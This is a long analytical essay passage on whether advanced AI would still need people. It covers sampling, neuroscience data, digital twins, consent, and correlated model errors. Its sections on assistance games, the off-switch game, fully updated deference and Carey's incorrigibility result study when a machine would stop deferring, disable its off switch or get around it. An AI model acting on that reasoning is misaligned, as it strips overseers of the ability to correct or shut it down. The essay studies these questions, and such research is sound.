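Chaos makes predictions very sensitive to small errors in measuring the starting state. In Dekan's example, the first few collisions of a billiard ball are easy to predict, but by the ninth the gravity of a person standing beside the table makes a difference. If each collision multiplies a small error by ten, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely lets us predict only three more collisions. If people's lives are anything like this, no realistic improvement in measurement will make it possible to predict what a particular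 woman will be doing on a particular afternoon in twenty years.

An insurer can set a fair price for life insurance without knowing which customers will die, because it knows roughly how many will. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of a population that holds some opinion to within about 3 percentage points, 95 per cent of the time, and a sample of 10,000 reduces the margin to about 1 point. These margins are almost the same for a population of a million as for one of eight billion. A system that needed information about people in general would therefore gain little from most individuals.

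The stronger part of the case is Dekan's point that coarse models, though good enough for routine tasks, miss rare events. If one person in a million does something that changes a whole society, such as founding a religion, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. A 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 3 million. A system that cared about the direction of human history could not rely on a small panel, but it could watch large populations from a distance, since anyone who changes a society will soon appear in the records.

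A commenter on the essay proposed a compromise in which an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations but could do without them once the calibration had succeeded. Dekan doubted that the calibration could succeed, and the commenter answered that even a working simulation would have to be checked against real people. How long an AI would need them depends on whom it simulates. A model fitted to people who grew up before the telephone would predict their great-grandchildren badly, so a system that simulates living people has to keep collecting data from them. A system that simulates only the people of 2026 can stop once it has the data it needs.

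Dekan also draws on Iain M. Banks, whose novels describe simulations of people so detailed that the simulated people are alive. If that is right, an AI that simulated a society in enough detail would have created new people rather than done without them. The worry does not apply to statistical models, such as an insurer's table of death rates, because they contain no simulated people.

Another commenter objected that further digits of π can also be learned only by computing them, yet nobody concludes that an AI would devote itself to that. This is a fair criticism of any argument that something is worth watching simply because it is impossible to predict. Whether an AI would spare people in order to watch them depends on its goals.

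### A cubic millimetre of mouse brain

Brains are the obvious place to look for biological information that might help AI itself, because they are efficient in ways that no textbook explains. They run on very little power, and a child learns to speak after hearing perhaps a hundred million words at most, whereas large language models train on trillions.

In 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how the researchers recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then reconstructed the same tissue with electron microscopes and found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The reconstruction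 contains errors, and the researchers have proofread only some of the neurons. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as the mapped piece, and a human brain is more than a million times as large.

The combination matters because a wiring diagram alone does not show what the wires do. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes 14 recording sessions in which the mouse stood or walked on a treadmill with its head fixed while a camera tracked its pupil. The researchers could image the wiring in dead tissue, but they needed a living animal to record the activity.

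So far, AI has helped this research more than the research has helped AI. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how each neuron would respond to pictures the mouse had never seen, then ran experiments on the network that would have taken far too long on the animal. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model of this kind, which the researchers also used to relate the neurons' activity to their anatomy. These advances in neuroscience have not yet given AI developers a better way to build or train general-purpose systems.

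Earlier brain research did more for AI. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and their work inspired the layered networks that later made computers good at recognising images. Researchers may well find more in brains that is useful to AI. But the computer scientists who used Hubel and Wiesel's discovery needed only the published results, not access to living cats.

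### The only evolved minds anyone has seen

Earth is the only planet known to have produced intelligent life, so it is the only example available to anyone studying how minds evolve or what sort of civilisation might exist elsewhere. A commenter on Dekan's essay thinks an AI might want to study these questions to predict the behaviour of other AIs it could meet in space and of the civilisations that made them.

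Earth provides somewhat more than a single case of intelligence, because large brains have evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses. But these animals share common ancestors and the same basic biochemistry, so a feature they all have may be necessary or merely inherited. We also cannot use Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where it did.

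Because there is only one example, losing it would be unusually serious, and even a large archive of fossils, genomes and brains would not replace all of it. For instance, what crows will be like in a million years cannot be read from their present genomes. An AI patient enough to be interested in that question would want to leave the crows alone, and perhaps people too. But an AI interested only in how human intelligence arose would need evidence about the past, and it could finish measuring whatever remains of that evidence.

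### Samples in place of speakers

Living things hold information that no record contains and that nobody could derive from the records. The strongest reply to the biological argument is that an AI could get most of this information by measurement, and that samples would usually be enough. About 16 relatives were enough for an aphid protein, and MICrONS mapped its cubic millimetre from one mouse. Two people's genomes are identical at more than 99 per cent of positions, so after the first few thousand genomes, each additional one adds very little apart from rare variants.

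The reply has limits, because a file of DNA does not show what the organism does with it, as the failed virus designs demonstrate. No number of sequences will reveal the order in which a protein folds, because that order left no signal in them, according to the essay on coevolution. Future questions may also need measurements that nobody has taken. These are good reasons to keep frozen tissue, seeds and living populations as well as the data, and to keep them accessible.

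The need to study living things is a much stronger reason to preserve them than to keep people as contributors of knowledge. Researchers studying how the human body responds to a new virus need living people, and may want to ask them how they feel. But for most of the information in this section, it makes no difference what the people or animals know. A violin maker's blood sample, for example, contains her genome even if she never tells anyone about violins.

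## Can a machine know what people want without asking them?

A blood sample can reveal a violin maker's genome, but not whether she would rather sell her workshop or leave it to her apprentice. People seem to have special authority on questions like this. If she sincerely says the apprentice should have it, a stranger with more data is in a poor position to correct her.

She might have that authority because she is the best source on what she wants, in which case a machine that knew her well enough could replace her. Or she might have it because the decision is hers to make, however well anyone else can predict it. Most technical work on the question treats her as a source.

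### Serving someone else's preferences

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model now known as an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but at the start only the person knows them. The robot assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and revises the probabilities as it sees what the person does. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

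Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask. In one of the researchers' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea of θ learns only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. But if both understand that making one of each signals only a slight preference, she can make one of each, worth 1, and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her can therefore tell it more than it would learn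 by watching her work as usual.

Early assistance games allowed for at most about ten possible preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method that can handle about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The designers still have to decide which goals count as possible, and much of the later dispute is about what happens if they get this wrong.

### When it pays to let a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a second model to examine when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. Being switched off is worth 0.

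Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she knows which it is, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to her, which is the value of the information in her choice.

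If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 0.4 this falls to 2, and the robot no longer gains anything by waiting. It also gains nothing if it already knows whether the action is good, because it can avoid the bad action by itself.

| | Average value if the robot decides | Average value if the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Robot unsure, person always right | 2 | 6 |
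| Robot unsure, person wrong 20% of the time | 2 | 4 |
| Robot unsure, person wrong 40% of the time | 2 | 2 |
| Robot knows, person always right | 6 | 6 |
| Robot knows, person wrong 20% of the time | 6 | 4 |

With stakes as even as these, the robot should wait only if the person is wrong less often than it would be. If it is 60 per cent sure of its plan, it should wait for anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but if it is 99 per cent sure, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has very poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

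*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. The robot never bypasses a perfectly rational person, but it defers to a fallible one only if it is uncertain. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot permanently uncertain, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants makes worse decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that knew a person's preferences perfectly might still not know a fact about the world, such as that a bridge is closed. It would then need her local knowledge, but not her special authority about what she wants.

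### After the last question

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about a person's preferences only from her decision to press the switch. Suppose it could also learn them by reading her letters and watching her for a week. It could then act only if the action was good, for an average payoff of 6. Leaving the decision to her would average only 5 if she errs 10 per cent of the time. And if she might switch the robot off before the week is over, it would do better to disable the switch first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility as a limitation of their model.

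Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the story about the transmission from space, calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A machine may defer to people while they know something about its goal that it does not. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer. A machine that expects to reach that point already has a reason to avoid being switched off before then.

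The redundancy argument can also be applied to values, since a machine stops needing people once it knows what they want or has an easier way to find out. This might be harmless if the machine has good goals. Yudkowsky worries about a machine whose goals are wrong in a way it can't discover by asking. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes a machine built to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but once someone answers "red" it has nothing more to ask.

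The post also records a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind both games. Russell objected that the paperclip machine starts out certain that people want paperclips, and that nobody should build a machine that gives the truth a probability of zero. He argued that a machine with a reasonable prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence) would gradually converge on what people want and act cautiously in the meantime. Even if it ended up slightly wrong and gave people 99.9 per cent of the value a perfect machine would, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

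The 99.9 per cent in this reply measures the loss, which can be large even when the mistake looks small. For example, a plan that accounts for 999 of the 1,000 things people care about might leave out clean air. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when more information isn't worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before the machine is certain. He expects any learning rule we now know how to write to have settled by then on something far from human values. He accepted that a perfect rule would produce a machine worth having, though not one that people could switch off.

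Both men therefore expect a machine to stop consulting people once it can learn nothing more from them. They disagree about whether it will have the right answer by then.

### A machine that is wrong about what it needs to know

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove a machine's reason to listen. In one of the paper's games, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which, so the action either gains 2 or loses 50. A safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

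The faulty machine calculates an expected payoff of at least 2 from the risky action, whatever θ is, so nothing she says about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ = 1, and a loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. Since the payoff is never more than 2, the average is negative however she plays. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from obeying.

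A switch that the machine cannot overrule does help. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine chooses the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can find a way around the switch.

The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume the machine assigns the right probabilities to the person's possible preferences. Carey thinks it is unrealistic to rely on this assumption, since an off switch is meant to work when the designers have made a mistake. A bug can ruin almost any safety scheme, but a switch that depends on one small, well-tested piece of code has far fewer places for a bug than a machine's whole model of what people value.

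Carey's game also exposes an ambiguity in the redundancy argument, because the value of a report depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. The faulty machine calculates that the person's warning is worth nothing, although a correct calculation shows that it could prevent a loss of 50. A machine could therefore conclude that people are redundant when their information would be most useful to it.

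### Preferences that keep changing

In an assistance game, a person's preferences (θ) stay fixed, but people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review of patients' end-of-life preferences, which found that most were stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. A machine that had once learned everything about these patients would later have been wrong about what some of them wanted.

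People may also have no preference about a new choice until they have thought about it. If the violin maker has never considered selling her workshop, her letters and her brain may contain no answer. She has to work one out, and could reach a different one after talking to her apprentice.

These are good reasons to keep asking, but only if machines cannot predict how people will change their minds or what they will decide. Researchers have recently begun to test how well language models predict individuals.

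### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions in their place. In the best-known early study, from 2024, researchers used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had simulations of them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers originally reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

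*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the revised version of the study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and makes such a figure easier to interpret.

| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation given age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
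| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone is 75 per cent as accurate as people are about themselves, though it uses no information about any individual. The best simulation without special training closed about two thirds of the remaining gap, which is impressive, but it used what people had said in interviews. In those interviews, people directly stated the answers to about a tenth of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four tenths. In five economic games played for real money, no version of the Claude simulation predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice did.

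Other studies have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then compared each person's answers with their twin's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the twins averaged 0.748. Models given only basic demographic facts scored 0.746, models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

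A model can raise these scores by knowing how people in general answer. Peng and colleagues also tested whether the twins reflected differences between individuals, by checking whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did the same. The average correlation was only about 0.20, against 0.15 with demographic facts alone, so the 500 answers added only a little information about individuals.

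The low correlation might mean only that people answer at random, which no twin could predict. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this with data from people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. It measured how far each answer was from the average answer to that question, and found that 61 per cent of the variance in these differences was stable over time. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander leaves. The model, which had hundreds of the person's answers to other questions, recovered about a tenth of that part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

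Two other studies found the same pattern. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether using digital twins lets researchers question fewer people without losing precision. The twins often reproduced average results but revealed little about who differed from the average, and newer models or richer information did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models' personality predictions mostly stayed close to what is typical of the population, with limited exceptions.

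Park and colleagues may have gotten better results partly because many of their questions concerned politics, religion and family, which people often discuss in a long interview about their lives. Ahn and colleagues also found that models did much better on questions about which policies people support than on most others. A twin seems to predict a new answer well when some earlier answer is relevant to it.

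For now, asking people usually works much better than predicting what they will say, but this may not last. Most of what the models missed was stable, and therefore predictable in principle, and some of it could be predicted from data the models already had. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same personal records, using other people's answers to each question as a guide. It explained about 15 per cent of the variance in the differences, compared with 5 per cent for the language model.

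### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

Predicting someone's behavior perfectly would not be enough to establish what they want. Suppose a machine knows that a violin maker will refuse every offer for her workshop. She may refuse because she wants to keep it. But she might also want to sell and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or have no preference and refuse by reflex. Her behavior would be the same in all three cases, so watching her for longer would not show which is true.

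Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is then p(R). Now define an opposite planner, −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that

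(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Two people with opposite preferences would behave identically if they also pursued those preferences in opposite ways. Any reward function fits a person's behaviour if one can freely choose the planner, meaning the way she turns preferences into actions.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not work here. Reversing both signs barely lengthens an explanation. The explanation that she acts by reflex is simpler than a realistic one, because it needs little more than a description of what she does. A realistic explanation has to separate her wishes from her particular mix of forgetfulness, impatience and false beliefs. This part of the result is not fully rigorous, since the length of an explanation depends on the language used to write it.

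A smoker may buy a packet every morning and say every evening that he wants to stop. A machine could predict both the purchases and the statements without knowing whether to deliver his cigarettes or hide them. To decide, it would need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, for instance that what people want on calm reflection counts for more than what they do on impulse. They compare the difficulty to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot imply what ought to be.

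An answer is also behaviour, so the result does not show that asking is better than watching. The smoker's statement that he wants to stop helps only if we assume that he means it and that his evening self is the better judge. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. A machine could learn from books which assumptions people make, but it would still have to assume that they are the right ones.

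So the inference premise is false for values, at least if the machine starts with only observations. People can contribute the assumptions for interpreting the data, which more data would not replace. But they may need to do this only once, because a machine whose designers build in good assumptions can work out the rest without further help. If the assumptions are bad, the machine may not recognise a later correction as a correction.

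### A correct prediction is not consent

Suppose the violin maker has injured her hand. An operation would probably restore more movement than a splint, but it might leave her less feeling in her fingertips. Neither treatment is medically better, so the choice depends on what matters more to her. An AI that is never wrong about such choices predicts that she would choose the operation.

If she is awake in the next room, the surgeon still has to ask her. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, the main ethical principle for adults who can make their own decisions is to respect their autonomy and be guided by their wishes. A surgeon who sedated her and operated based on the prediction would wrong her even though she would have chosen the same treatment.

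If she is unconscious and the decision cannot wait, the prediction matters much more. Doctors and relatives in many countries are then supposed to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives and other representatives often predict patients' wishes inaccurately and find the task very stressful. Patients could leave written instructions, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* observes that most do not, and that the instructions often fail to cover the situation that arises.

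*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal, in 2014, to use a statistical model to predict a patient's choice. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical illnesses and base predictions on facts such as age, education and religion. A newer proposal is to train a language model on the patient's own messages and other digital traces. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those traces show what the patient wanted, doctors and relatives can read them directly, and if they do not, the model will fall back on what similar people want. This objection underestimates what a model might infer from many small clues that would each mean little to a relative reading old messages. But it is a fair warning about today's models, because digital twins stay close to the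 average.

The imaginary AI is equally accurate whether the violin maker is awake or unconscious, so the duty to ask her when she is awake cannot depend on a gap in the AI's knowledge. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and an ethical claim that doctors should follow that decision. A machine can answer the factual question, but the ethical claim applies only because the patient cannot decide for herself. When she can, her agreement gives the surgeon permission he did not have before, as well as expressing her preference. Similarly, a lawyer who knew for certain that the violin maker would sell her workshop on Friday could not transfer it to the buyer on Thursday.

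Someone who judges actions only by their results may object that we insist on consent because real predictions are often wrong and powerful people abuse them, so the rule would have no purpose if the predictor were perfect and honest. Part of the reply is that most people mind being bypassed. Suppose the action in the off-switch game is worth 10 to the human, but acting without asking lowers that value by 1. Even a robot that already knows her answer should then ask, because asking yields 10 and not asking yields 9. An assistance game can easily include such a preference, but the robot would then weigh asking against other goods and could skip it whenever it took too long. People who regard consent as a right think that a surgeon may not skip asking just because the operating theatre is busy.

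On that view, people keep the role of giving consent however much a machine knows. This does not refute the redundancy argument, which is about what people know. The surgeon would still need the violin maker's consent even if he had already predicted everything she could tell him. People also have this role only with a machine or in a society that respects consent. A machine that does not respect it has no reason to ask for permission, and the better it can predict people's answers, the less information it loses by not asking.

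## Does a human perspective catch errors that AI systems share?

A person who makes different mistakes from an AI system may be worth consulting even if the system knows everything she knows. Even if AI systems reason better than people on average, consulting more of them won't help in a case they all get wrong.

Her advantage would come from her perspective. In *Making the Difference*, the social scientist Scott Page (2007) defines a perspective as a way of representing the available options. The representation determines which options are next to each other. In one example, a cook with a bland soup reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If the cook had arranged the same spices by colour, she might have tried cinnamon.

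### When a worse guess improves the average

Page is known for an identity about groups that average their estimates. Suppose n judges make estimates s₁ to sₙ, the average of these estimates is c and the truth is θ. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the second is their diversity, which measures how widely the estimates spread around their own average.

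If the truth is 10 and three AI systems each estimate 14, their diversity is zero and the squared error of their average is 16. If a person who estimates 4 replaces one of them, the average falls to 10.67 and its squared error to 0.44, even though she is further from the truth than the system she replaces.

| Estimates (truth = 10) | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|
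| AI 14, AI 14, AI 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| AI 14, AI 14, person 4 | 22.67 | 22.22 | 0.44 |
| AI 14, AI 14, person 20 | 44 | 8 | 36 |
| AI 9, AI 10, AI 11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| AI 9, AI 10, person 4 | 12.33 | 6.89 | 5.44 |

In the third row, the person's estimate is too high, like those of the AI systems, and she more than doubles the group's error. In the last row, she gives the same estimate that helped so much before, but she replaces a system whose error had cancelled out another's. When two systems estimate 14, a third judge improves the group with any estimate between −10 and 14. She can be almost 20 too low and still help, but she does harm if she is more than 4 too high.

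Page concludes that diversity matters as much as accuracy when a group makes predictions. His equation, in which a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, is correct. But adding a less accurate person usually changes both terms, and the equation holds even when she makes the group's prediction worse. It also assumes that the group takes an unweighted average. An AI that knew its estimates were always 4 too high could subtract 4 without her help. She is useful only against an error that the AI systems share and have not noticed.

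### Random teams and the best teams

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, problem solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver moved along the circle using its own list of three step lengths and stopped when none of them led to a higher number. Ten solvers chosen at random did better together than the ten that were best individually. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers use similar steps and get stuck in the same places, whereas in a random group another solver can usually continue where one has stopped.

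They also proved a theorem with four conditions: no solver always finds the best answer alone, every solver is competent, someone can improve on any answer except the best, and fairly large teams come from a large pool. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, each matched to a face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six, and the assumptions guarantee that the six together find the best answer. The rival team is the best fifty from 10,000 throws, which are all copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that copies do no better than one solver alone, so this team sometimes fails.

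Thompson concludes that the theorem does not apply to hiring, because nobody hires fifty copies of one employee. Her objection is weaker for AI, because a company can run fifty copies of its best model. But the company can also give the copies different parts of a problem, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

Thompson reran Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result. She then built teams that were as diverse as possible by their measure, and all of these teams did worse than a typical random team. She attributes the original result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes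 that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Whether people improve a group of AI systems therefore depends on how those systems actually err.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

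Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people choose them too. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error when they had all answered correctly. Such mistakes could explain part of the increase in shared errors with accuracy, though probably not the whole pattern.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote wrong. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent. Including weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but even the best model missed many questions that another model got right.

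Another study, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), asked four models yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions, out of at most 3,000. Someone who reads one of these scripts could correct some of those answers, but they would be supplying a fact rather than a different perspective.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. If several judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging n of them multiplies the error variance by

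ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three similar models reduces the variance by only 15 per cent, and averaging more of them could never reduce it by more than 23 per cent. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three people would reduce the variance by 53 per cent.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. When an unforeseeable event happens, human and AI forecasters are all wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

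### Twenty-five models and a river

AI systems might still be useful critics of one another if they differed in how they approached the many questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models and discuss 25 of them in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, based on ones that real users had made, and collected 50 answers to each. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

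In their best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They examined answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90 per cent of the answers used the river and only 3 per cent used weaving, with the rest scattered among many other comparisons. In their own test of 15 newer models, the river appeared in about 80 per cent of answers.

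Their more important objection is that two answers to the same request get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So some convergence is real, but less than the headline figures suggest.

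The original study also did not ask people for metaphors, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, compared people with models on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

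Better instructions can make models' answers more varied, but perhaps only superficially. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety more than tripled. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Is AI narrowing science?

If people rely on AI when choosing what to study, their own perspectives may converge as well. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this in natural science in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The final version, published in Nature, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, about 311,000 of which used AI methods. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread. Papers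 that used AI were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than the others, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

Most of the AI in this study was older machine learning, not language models. Hao and colleagues found that AI users concentrate on topics with plenty of data, which may explain the narrowing even if AI systems do not reason alike. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the use of language models in medicine at first widened the range of knowledge but eventually narrowed it.

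Other studies have found effects in the opposite direction. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored more than a million papers for creativity, using measures of novelty and citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. This is compatible with narrowing, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way while clustering around the same topics. Hill and Stein (2026) provide a clearer counterexample in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, which drew researchers into neglected areas.

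More capable AI may also affect science differently from today's AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which weak or moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill small gaps in familiar fields, while sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore. The evidence so far does not show that AI inevitably narrows science. But adding people to a group helps little if they have already adopted an AI's way of seeing the problem.

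### Could an AI design its own critics?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book has a companion site called If Anyone Builds It, argue that however similar today's models are, a superintelligence could design advisers that need fewer resources than people and are more varied, since human brains are all variations on one kind. Today's models may be similar partly because companies use overlapping data and train models on one another's output, and a designer could change both.

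An AI that designs critics to check its work cannot deliberately vary an assumption it has not identified. Suppose it treats wind as a steady push on a bridge, ignoring gusts and vibrations. It could create critics that differ in how cautious they are and whether they reason in pictures or equations, but still teach them all the same faulty physics.

Randomness could help, as it did in Thompson's simulation. The designer could train minds on random selections of data, or let them evolve in different simulated worlds, without knowing which assumption needed to change. If one random design in a hundred lacked the mistake about wind, 300 independent designs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one without it.

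The designer would still have to recognise that this one dissenter was right and the other 299 wrong. In the test on Colombian law, at least one model nearly always had the correct answer, but a majority vote often missed it. Using another AI as a judge may not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake itself. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

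The designer could test a scale model of the bridge in a wind tunnel, which would prove the dissenter right without any human help. Where no test is possible, or the result would come too late, the designer would have little reason to trust a lone dissenting mind. It would have just as little reason to trust a dissenting human, unless people had often been right in similar disagreements.

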